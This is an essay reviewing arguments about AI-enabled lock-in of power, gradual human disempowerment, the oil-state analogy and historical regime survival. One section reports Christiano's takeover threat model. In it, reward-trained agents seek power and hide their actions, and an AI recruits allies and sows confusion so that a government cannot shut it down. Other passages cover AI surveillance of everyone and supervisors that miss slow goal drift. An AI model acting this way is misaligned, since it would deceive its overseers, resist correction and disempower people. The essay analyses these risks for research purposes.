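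Supervision has a similar weakness. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), goal drift is hard to catch as it happens because it builds up from actions that each look reasonable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a supervisor need not judge every action correctly if it prevents the catastrophic ones. Preventing those would stop a sudden betrayal, but it protects less against a slow change in the institution's purpose.

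A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid dangerous ideas altogether. It could train weak AI systems to recognise arguments that had caused trouble and keep them away from other AI systems. It could also halt philosophy, and if necessary all technological and social change, so that its AI never encountered a situation it had not considered in advance. Only a dominant institution could safely stop change, since one with rivals would fall behind. To outlast the Earth, it would have to develop space travel before it halted technology.

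This remedy also bears on a philosophical objection to the whole argument, which is that any institution that thinks hard enough about ethics may reach much the same conclusions, wherever it starts. This could happen if there are moral facts to discover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman grant that this is possible, and that if so, an institution could not both think freely about ethics and keep whatever values it liked. Their claim would then hold only for institutions that refused to think about certain questions. A dictator who wants to keep power may well refuse, so the objection offers little comfort.

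They are less certain about alignment and drift than about the other steps. They think an institution could probably eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but admit that they cannot identify and rule out every source. They are most confident that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, which it could do by stagnating completely. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

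### Staying dominant

The last step is to prevent outside disruption, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider it solid too, given their assumption of dominance. Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed constant, a civilisation would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years. AI systems would be less vulnerable, because diseases would not affect them and they could survive the main global danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which is dust that blocks the sun and kills crops, by running on nuclear power until it cleared.

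Other people are a more serious threat to entrenched power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman survey ways to escape such power, sort them into four kinds, and argue that AI could block all of them.

If the institution governs the whole world, no foreign power remains to intervene. This follows directly from the assumption that the institution is dominant. The only support offered for that assumption is that the world is more interconnected than ever, and that a world government has not been technically feasible for long enough for its absence to be much evidence that one won't arise.

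Ageing and death would matter less if medicine could stop people from ageing, or if AI systems held the power themselves. How much difference this would make is unclear. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power in other ways before old age removes them. Death may become the main threat only once a regime has dealt with the others.

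New technology has often favoured people with different values from those in charge. Agriculture, for example, probably made societies more accepting of hierarchy. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when people have invented everything important. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could end much sooner, because a dominant coalition with unlimited loyal AI could adopt any new technology itself. They are least sure about cybersecurity, since a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to attacks that a divided one would survive.

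Internal rebellion would fail because loyal AI would replace the forces that might defect, while overwhelming strength and surveillance would suppress resistance from everyone else. At the extreme, the institution could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, computing power comparable to a human brain cost an estimated $10 an hour to rent, so watching one person would have cost $88,000 a year. Watching everybody would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the annual cost of watching everybody would fall to between $8 billion and $19 trillion after two decades.

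They doubt that an institution would need to go nearly so far. It would mainly have to stop other people from building powerful weapons or leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might not even have to censor its critics, because they would have no means of removing it. A democracy might use the same methods to protect itself against any change not made by a vote.

### Constitutions, treaties and designed heirs

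The assumption of dominance limits the argument. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* partly relaxes it, though it too begins with a hegemon. The hegemon writes a constitution, aligns an AGI to enforce it, puts the police and armed forces under that AGI's authority, and stores copies of the AGI in several places. Whenever the hegemon doubts a later system, it reloads the original. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

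Written constitutions for AI already exist, though for a more modest purpose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts giving a model clear rules with cultivating good values and judgment. Anthropic keeps absolute rules for a few high-stakes matters, but warns that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, and does not intend the constitution as a rigid legal document. Such situations would arise constantly under a constitution meant to last a million years, so it would have to leave a great deal to the AGI's judgment, where drift is hardest to recognise.

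According to MacAskill, a single country could set up the same system within its borders. Its regime would become permanent if the country later became the hegemon or kept a share of world power. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator or a single winner if two countries signed a treaty for their AI-run armies to enforce, provided that each could verify how the other's systems worked. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such a treaty could remain binding even if both sides came to regret it.

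MacAskill also considers who would hold power over the long run. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who were willing to die could design their successors instead. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might one day be able to choose their children's. Citizens whose preferences were chosen to suit a regime would sincerely support it, so it would not need to spy on them.

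Values could also become permanent in a free society if people designed their heirs to hold them. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works similarly, a generation that designed its children to share its moral views could unintentionally end that progress. People might also make their own beliefs permanent. For example, a religious believer might choose to make their faith immune to evidence.

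Peace between rivals could make power permanent, just as the victory of one of them could. If defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way, each power could keep its initial share of resources indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this is most plausible in space, where whole star systems might be easy to defend. But on Earth, periods when defence had the advantage have always ended when someone invented a better way to attack.

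### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler does not have to achieve all this at once. In MacAskill's example of lock-in escape velocity, the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use that time to make another twenty years very likely, then use those twenty to secure another forty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe the same process and argue that it would appeal to rulers because they could spread the effort over time, improve their AI as they went, and decide later exactly what to make permanent. Rulers might begin the process simply to protect themselves, because if AGI sped up technology and war, a human leader could face centuries' worth of upheaval in a few years.

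To work out whether the process ends in permanence, call each period in power a term, and let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the chances of losing power in each one. The chance of never losing it is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

If the risk of losing power is 10% in the first term and halves each term after that, the chance of keeping power forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81%. If the risk stays at 10%, the chance of still holding power shrinks towards zero as the terms go by. In general, a holder whose risk is always below 100% has some chance of lasting forever only if the risks for all terms add up to a finite number.

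| Risk of losing power in each term | In power after 10 terms | After 100 terms | After 1,000 terms | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the number of the term) | 74% | 59% | 47% | 0% |
| 10%, halving each term | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10%, halving until it reaches 0.1%, then constant | 81% | 74% | 30% | 0% |

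In the second row the risk does fall towards zero, only too slowly, and the holder is still certain to lose power eventually.

Longer terms do not guarantee permanence either. Suppose that "very likely" in MacAskill's example means a 95% chance of surviving each term, and that each term is twice as long as the last. The first 17 terms would cover 1.3 million years, and the holder would have a 42% chance of surviving them all. The holder would still eventually fall, because the risk per term never shrinks. But the difference between a million years and forever hardly matters to anyone alive today.

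Most of the danger to the holder comes early. If the risk of losing power halves each term, the chance of never losing it rises from 81% at the start to 90% after one term, 95% after two and 97.5% after three, so opponents who wait three terms have lost most of their chance to remove the holder. MacAskill thinks the decisive period could come before the technology for permanent control exists, and that reaching escape velocity may already be possible. The American founders might turn out to have reached it if the United States wins the race to build superintelligence and AGI then enforces a version of their ideas.

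The weak point is the assumption that the risk keeps halving. A holder can reduce the risk from rebels or old age by spending more on control, but may not be able to do much about a flaw that all its AI systems share, or about a rival that is also improving. If any such danger stays constant, the total risk can't fall below that level, as in the last row of the table.

### Karnofsky's doubts about competition

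Holden Karnofsky's main worry about the argument is competition between societies. On his blog Cold Takes, he named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case that this could be the most important century in history, and said he was "far from confident" in his thinking about it. He expects technology to deal with ageing, generational change, natural disasters and the difficulty of monitoring a large society. But he sees no particular reason for it to end conflict between societies, so a government with complete control at home could still lose a war.

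A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, made a related objection. The reader argued that if several immortal rulers or AI institutions with different values fight one another, natural selection should operate among them, and the future would be no more settled than the course of evolution.

Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might stop. The first developer of very advanced AI could turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of centuries of progress. The major powers could agree to divide up space and leave one another alone. Settlements in space could also prove easier to defend than to attack. The first reason depends on how quickly rivals catch up, and nobody can yet test the other two.

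The future might be predictable even if competition continues. Karnofsky describes a world in which the most ambitious and aggressive digital beings spread through the galaxy and do little but compete for resources. This would count as lock-in under the predictive definition, even though no individual holder of power would be secure. He also imagines a world that stays open and unpredictable, possibly because people take deliberate steps to keep it that way.

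Such steps could be necessary because lock-in may become likely over long periods. Karnofsky points out that a society that has not locked itself in can always do so later, whereas a government that wants lock-in might need only a few years to make it permanent. If the chance of entering a permanent state were only 0.1% a year, the chance of entering one within a thousand years would be 63%. This reasoning assumes that the state is permanent, which is the point in dispute. If locked-in regimes instead had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, the world would spend only about 9% of its time under one in the long run.

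## The view that people could lose power without anyone seizing it

MacAskill's argument about permanent rule starts with someone who wants to stay in power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence without such a person. They say economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and buy products. If AI ended that dependence, these systems could gradually stop serving people's interests, even if no ruler planned it and no AI system rebelled.

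People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also steer them without trying to. A café's customers can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and the customers have money mainly because somebody wants their work too. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. Even the most brutal governments depended on human labour, so people kept some influence over them, and those that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

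Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. General-purpose AI could do that other work too. Firms would have strong reasons to replace people, because an AI system can be copied in minutes while a human expert takes years to train, and because employers pay payroll taxes and minimum wages only for humans. A firm that kept its staff out of loyalty would lose business to one that replaced its workers. Some of the damage could come before AI can do the work, since students and employers have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to make worthless.

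### One turn of the cycle

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in the economy, the state and culture would reinforce one another. An example with invented numbers shows how. In an imaginary country, workers earn 60 of every 100 units of national income, about the same share as in the United States, and owners earn the other 40. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, so it collects 26 units, 69% of them from wages.

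| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Profits | 40 | 160 |
| Tax revenue | 26 | 44 |
| Share of tax revenue from wages | 69% | 27% |

AI then doubles the economy and cuts labour's share to 20%. The country and its government are richer, but workers have lost a third of their income. A minister choosing between a training college and a power station for data centres now has a financial reason to prefer the power station. Companies have four times as much profit and can spend some of it on lobbying.

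Culture is the part of the cycle where people might decide to resist. But AI systems now produce much of what people read and watch, and many people use them for companionship. The companies that profit from automation have the money to promote it, and the government has better tools for shaping opinion. Opposition is therefore weaker when the legislature considers dropping the rules that require a human to approve loans, diagnoses or dismissals. Once it drops them, firms replace more people, wages fall again, and the cycle repeats with workers in a worse position.

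People could lose power without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues call this milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably on dividends or state benefits but decide less and less. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford the basics.

In principle, taxes could easily replace the lost income. If the imaginary government raised its tax on profits to 50%, it would collect 92 units, more than enough to replace the 20 that workers had lost. So the argument depends more on whether people without economic leverage could still get such a tax passed, and keep it in place, than on whether AI destroys jobs.

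### Where the point of no return would be

Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but they leave open where any tipping point lies. Their reasoning implies that it comes when people no longer have enough money, expertise and votes that count to rebuild what they have lost. Each of these helps protect the others, so a society could pass the point without losing any one of them completely.

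*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) estimates when people's loss of power to AI could become irreversible. In its model, governments that have AGI spend their attention on visible crises and hand other decisions to AI because human deliberation is slow. Experts leave, and people get worse at making the decisions they have handed over. Below a critical level of human capacity, rebuilding it would require more resources than any institution is willing to commit. The simulation reaches this level in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if citizens have formal ways to contest AI decisions and governments reserve some attention for long-term problems.

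These dates follow from equations Sahoo chose, not from measurements of real governments, so they are weak evidence about timing. The model is more useful for showing what irreversibility could look like. In it, citizens still vote and representatives still pass budgets, but they mostly approve recommendations they cannot evaluate. Switching back gets harder over time, as in Arthur's model, but the obstacle is lost skill instead of an installed base of machines.

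### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a related argument about incentives, comparing AGI to oil. Most governments get back some of what they spend on schools, roads and courts in tax, because these make people more productive. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from selling a resource such as oil instead of taxing its citizens' work, gets little back. It therefore has less reason to provide these services, and its citizens have less to bargain with.

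Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" to be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs people to run its ministries and armed forces. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The curse would be taking hold if rich countries came to depend on AI companies for a similar share of their revenue.

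Political scientists have argued for decades over whether oil harms democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Such comparisons can mislead, because weak institutions may lead to both oil dependence and dictatorship. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods. It found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and some of its results suggested the opposite.

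Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil. Rulers had enough money to rule without depending on their citizens only after governments nationalised the industry. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger from AI depends on who collects the profits as well as on how large the profits are. Given this dispute, the oil analogy is a plausible warning about AI, but not an established law that can simply be extended to it.

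Norway is the best-known exception. It has used its oil income to build a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen, and it remains a democracy. But it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service long before it found oil. *The Intelligence Curse* cites research by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norwegians went on working and paying taxes, so their history cannot show whether a democracy would survive if its government hardly needed its citizens.

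Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how far autocracies with similar resources can differ. Each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Eibl and Hertog, whose research *The Intelligence Curse* draws on, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed rulers in Oman and most of the Gulf monarchies to build welfare states.

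Omanis' ability to threaten the ruler thus protected them more than the value of their work did. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives way under threat can later return to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove the threat. Although Omanis became healthier, they gained no legal means of removing the sultan. A similar bargain over AI could therefore leave people well cared for without making the loop any easier to undo.

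### AI systems as holders of power

Power could pass to AI systems through many small decisions that each make sense. A manager might ask an AI system which supplier to choose, then approve its choices in bulk, then stop checking because the system is usually right and a competitor has already stopped. Kulveit and colleagues expect decisions about investment, hiring and purchasing to pass to AI systems in the same way, as AI work becomes too fast, large and complex for people to supervise closely. Some AI systems might even effectively own themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* stresses that people could lose control in this way even if developers managed to stop AI systems from seeking power.

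It is hard to say who would hold power in such a world. If millions of systems each pursued a narrow commercial target, their combined activity could shape the economy without any of them favouring the result. If power is defined as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, people would have lost power without anyone gaining it. Some ways of escaping the situation would then be unavailable, since there would be no ruler to die and no ruling coalition to split. But nobody would be working to keep the arrangement in place either, so it would last only as long as competition and dependence sustained it.

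Paul Christiano fears a faster change, after which it would be clearer who held power. He helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

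In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) argues that AI companies may soon automate AI research completely. Each improvement would then provide more and better automated researchers to make the next. Within six months, this could produce more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. Meanwhile, developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Christiano expects that, without much better alignment, people would permanently lose control of any superintelligence built this way.

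A takeover could begin without force. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its powers. A shutdown would be even harder in a society that already depended on AI for its food supply and hospitals, so gradual disempowerment could make a sudden takeover easier.

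Christiano's estimates vary with the conditions attached to them:

| When | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 4% within one year, 15% within three | All things considered |
| November 2026, lectures | About 50% within three years | Development continues as fast as possible |
| November 2026, interview | Nearer 10% than 1% within one year | All things considered |

In the same interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. Christiano knows the field unusually well but has said that these estimates do not come from a precise model. Christiano thinks much still depends on people, since the risk is lower if governments and companies slow development, which they can do only while they have the power to.

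### Is labour losing its leverage?

If AI is already weakening workers' position, employment data should show some sign of it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, using payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

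An earlier version of this result put the decline at 16%. Iscenko and Millet (2026), of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, argued that this was a predictable effect of the sharpest tightening of monetary policy in decades, which began in the year ChatGPT was released. Higher interest rates may explain part of the gap, but they have become less convincing as the full explanation because the gap kept widening long after the rate rises of 2022 and 2023.

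AI may be making it harder for young people to start some careers, but most workers have not lost their place in the economy. This is consistent with gradual disempowerment being in its early stages, and also with it never happening. Employment is also only a rough guide to workers' leverage, because people can keep their jobs but lose the ability to win a strike if their employer could use AI to carry on without them.

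The gap among young workers could matter more for reversibility than its size suggests. Today's junior staff would normally become the experienced staff of the 2030s, so if firms stop training them, there may be few people left who could take the work back from AI or judge whether AI was doing it well.

### Voters, owners and opponents

People who lose their jobs can still vote, so an unemployed majority could elect a government that taxed AI profits heavily, as in the imaginary country. Masi and Ricciuti's findings also give some reason to expect established democracies to cope. Kulveit and colleagues answer that wealth influences both policy and public opinion, so people may keep the legal right to vote while it has less effect. Their answer is plausible, and it implies that a tax or a public share in AI companies would be much easier to win while the economy still needed most voters as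 workers.

AI companies also have human owners. If the owners stay in charge, a small part of humanity gains a great deal of power, rather than humanity as a whole losing it. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an early version of part of Drago and Laine's series, describes this outcome, in which AI that replaces labour makes people who are already powerful more effective and more entrenched. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even the owners would stay in charge, because an owner who insisted on making decisions personally would lose to one who left them to AI.

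That reply works only while owners have to compete. A company or state with no serious rivals could keep human decision-making even though it is slow. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant holder of this kind, which chooses what to preserve. Stronger competition makes it more likely that everyone loses power and less likely that one holder keeps it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although new technologies have usually provoked conflict over their use. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing that it will fail. Jedlička therefore thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the AI arrives, and that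 the upheaval could redirect or reverse the trend.

This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as inevitable. In the small model of the loop, opposition that grew as people lost influence would slow the loop and could stop it. But people need some power to oppose anything, so if their means of resisting shrank faster than their anger grew, the opposition would come too late. Jedlička does not rule this out, and includes lock-in among the social mechanisms that could shape the outcome.

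Researchers also disagree about how well institutions serve people today. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues assume that institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that a majority of Americans generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Other political scientists have pointed out that rich and middle-income Americans wanted the same thing on most of these questions. If Gilens and Page are right, ordinary Americans have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues assume, and less ability to stop the process once it begins.

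## The view that entrenched power always breaks, and the historical cases

None of the great empires of a thousand years ago survives. Their rulers had strong reasons to make their power permanent, and some controlled their societies tightly, but all eventually lost it to invaders, rebels, heirs or their own generals. Sceptics of lock-in think this happened because dominance tends to cause decay, rather than by luck, and that AI would have to overturn this old pattern to make anyone's power permanent.

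### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson, who had earlier criticised Karnofsky's writing on lock-in, reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He objects that the book treats two different processes as one. In the first, a power with fixed values would take over the world and stop anyone from departing from them. In the second, nobody would take over, and competition would gradually favour whichever values help people, firms or AI systems to survive and multiply. Karnofsky's galaxy of competing digital beings would be an example of the second.

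MacAskill's case for a takeover relies on software's ability to copy itself and live indefinitely. Hanson replies that many immortal beings could keep competing forever. Biologists thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. A long life also does not keep values fixed, since firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Hanson thinks only one scenario in MacAskill's book could plausibly produce a permanent ruler, the one in which a single AI's abilities suddenly overtake everyone else's, and he considers it unlikely.

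Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since answered Hanson's point about values in detail, proposing error-corrected copies and fresh restarts. They have no comparable answer to his point about takeover, because they assume dominance at the outset. The takeover objection is therefore the more damaging one, and its strength depends on how far ahead the first developer of very advanced AI would get.

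Hanson also thinks that MacAskill's proposal could cause the problem it is meant to prevent. MacAskill wants humanity to spend a long time reflecting on its values before making any irreversible choices, with rules to stop one country or culture from crowding out the rest. Only a strong central power could enforce such rules, and Hanson expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under open competition.

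### Would a world government rot?

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson contrasts systems that improve with age and systems that decay. Competitive industries keep innovating, while the individual firms in them slow down. Large computer programs decay for a fairly well-understood reason. Whenever programmers add a feature or adapt the program to new hardware, they tend to connect parts that used to be separate. Later changes then affect more of the program and cost more, until the owners start again from scratch. Legal systems also become more tangled with age, although someone occasionally tidies them up, as Justinian did with Roman law.

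*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), which Hanson cites, provides the best evidence that states decay. Marten Scheffer and colleagues analysed how long hundreds of premodern states lasted and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries, then stayed at the higher level. Lock-in escape velocity instead requires a risk that keeps falling. Firms fall in between, because their risk of disappearing doesn't seem to depend on their age.

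Internal decay could eventually bring down a holder of power that seemed to be getting safer. For example, its risk of losing power to rivals and rebels might start at 10% in the first decade and halve every decade after that, while its risk of collapse from decay starts at 0.1% and doubles every decade.

| Decade | Risk from rivals and rebels | Risk from decay | Total, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
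| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 0.8% | 2% |
| 7 | 0.16% | 6.4% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 51% | 51% |

For forty years this holder of power would appear to be reaching escape velocity, but in the eleventh decade it would be certain to collapse. An observer with only the first forty years of data couldn't easily tell it apart from a holder that would last forever.

These numbers are invented, and Hanson raises rot as a question about world government, not as an established law. The comparison with software also has a weakness, since programs decay largely because the hardware and customers around them change. A government that halted technological and social change would remove much of that cause. Hanson also asks whether keeping a system simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot.

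Even if rot ended a world government, it might leave no one in a position to build something better. When Rome decayed, its neighbours took over its territory, but a world government would have no neighbours. Hanson lists this among its dangers, because one failure could bring down everything at once.

Hanson's confidence in rot also depends on governments staying as incompetent as they are. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson argues that a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long, but worries about one run by futarchy, a system of his own design in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. If its goal were to preserve itself, it might be good at preventing rivals while its civilisation shrank towards extinction. AI could also make governments more competent, so this exception is relevant to power entrenched through AI.

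### Institutions that undermine themselves

*A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin 2004) explains more precisely how a stable institution can bring about its own end. It considers institutions that last because nobody gains by departing from them. Such an institution depends on conditions that look fixed from year to year, such as how rich or well armed each group is, but it slowly changes them. It reinforces itself if these changes make it stable in a wider range of circumstances, and undermines itself if they narrow that range. An institution that keeps undermining itself is eventually destroyed by a shock it would once have survived.

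Two medieval Italian republics illustrate the difference. From 1194, Genoa kept the peace between its rival clans by hiring an outsider, the podestà, to govern for a limited term with his own soldiers. No clan dared to attack while the podestà could side with its opponents. But each clan still had good reason to stay armed and organised, so the rivalry continued, and the system broke down in the 14th century. Venice adopted rules that made clan membership less useful. Its clans weakened, and the republic survived until Napoleon's army arrived in 1797.

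A government that played rival AI companies off against each other would resemble Genoa, because every company would keep building up its strength. Venice gives less support to the view that entrenched power always breaks. It shows that an institution can remove the forces that would have destroyed it from within, and the republic lasted until a foreign army ended it.

Ferrara's *The Development of Political Institutions* (2022) adds that institutions reproduce themselves through belief as well as through the increasing returns to power that Pierson described. People come to judge what is legitimate by the institution they already have. Either process can reverse, when the losers organise or people stop believing. Ferrara quotes Machiavelli's advice that rulers should be able to use force on subjects who "believe no longer". Until now, using force has required soldiers who still believed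 in the institution or at least expected it to pay them.

Rulers also make mistakes. *Democracy by Mistake* (Treisman, 2020) examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and found that at most about a third fitted theories in which the ruling elite deliberately chose to share power. In more than two-thirds, rulers who were trying to prevent democracy accidentally weakened themselves, for instance by calling an election they then lost. This strongly supports the sceptics, because no ruler can plan to avoid every error. The support would be weaker if AI advisers helped rulers judge such risks better, though an adviser that flattered its ruler could make the errors worse.

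### How rulers lose office

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted how authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008 when they didn't leave by natural death or by a regular procedure such as a vote. The cause was clear for 303 of them:

| What removed the leader | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
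| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Regime insiders have been far more dangerous to leaders than protesting crowds, though the crowds get most of the attention. The 68% covers only forced exits, but coups still account for about a third of all exits when leaders who died or left on schedule are included, according to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*.

The danger from insiders also depends on how much power the ruler has already taken from them. Most autocrats share power with allies who could remove them. A ruler can take power from these allies in small steps. Because a failed rebellion is so dangerous, the allies may tolerate each step until it is too late to resist. Svolik calls rulers who get this far "established autocrats". Few rulers manage it, but those who do tend to rule for a long time and to lose power by some means other than removal by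 their allies. Stalin died of a stroke, foreign troops overthrew Saddam Hussein, and an uprising ended Muammar Gaddafi's rule.

This is the closest thing in the data to a point of no return. Past it, one of the main ways of losing power is largely closed off, and the ruler's remaining risks come from elsewhere. Svolik's opening example, Syria, shows how those risks can combine. Bashar al-Assad, an eye doctor, inherited the presidency in 2000 after his father had spent years removing potential challengers. His family had ruled for 54 years when rebels drove him out in December 2024. They took Damascus less than two weeks after beginning their offensive, because much of the army wouldn't fight and neither Russia nor Iran rescued him as they had before.

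The fall of a ruler often leaves the regime in place. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, and defines a regime as the rules about who can lead and who has a say in policy. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime. Over half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy, as when Iran's clerics replaced the Shah, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

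How long a regime lasts depends heavily on its type, even without AI. Military regimes failed at a rate of about 13% a year and monarchies at about 2%. If those rates stayed constant, a monarchy would have a 13% chance of lasting a century, and a military regime about one chance in a million.

Geddes and colleagues also found that 69% of personalist dictators, who rule without a strong party or army to constrain them, were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. A ruler who expects prison has a strong reason to block every means of removal, so the threat of punishment can encourage entrenchment as well as deter abuses.

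### Defeat from abroad

Within two years of becoming chancellor of Germany in January 1933, Hitler had eliminated most domestic means of removing him from power. He gained the power to make laws without parliament in March 1933 and banned all other parties by July. In 1934 he had his main rivals in the Nazi movement killed, and the armed forces swore an oath to him personally. Economic recovery and early military victories brought him wide support, and the police suppressed most of those who still resisted. Officers tried to kill him in July 1944, when the war was already going badly, but failed.

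Foreign armies ended the Nazi regime in May 1945, after little more than twelve years. Germany's success had united its enemies. By the end of 1941 it was at war with Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, which had little in common except the wish to defeat it. In the small model of the loop, this is a case where the leakage of power rises as the holder grows. But defeating Germany took three of the world's largest economies, and a holder with no rivals of that size would not have faced such an alliance.

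Tokugawa Japan came closer to the lock-in argument's scenario, because its rulers held back a technology. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers for civil wars. The Tokugawa family won those wars and ruled as shoguns from 1603. They restricted gun-making to a few licensed workshops and bought fewer and fewer guns. They also made regional lords spend much of their time in the capital and leave their families there as hostages. In the 1630s they closed the country to most foreigners.

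Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made Tokugawa Japan famous as a case of a society abandoning an advanced weapon. Historians have since pointed out that guns never disappeared. Lords kept them in armouries, and villagers used them to scare animals away from crops. But Japanese firearms changed little for two centuries, while European and American ones improved a great deal.

In July 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay, and the Japanese shogunate could not stop it. The treaties that followed discredited the shogun. Rival lords in the south-west bought modern rifles and used them to help overthrow his government in 1868, ending 265 years of Tokugawa rule.

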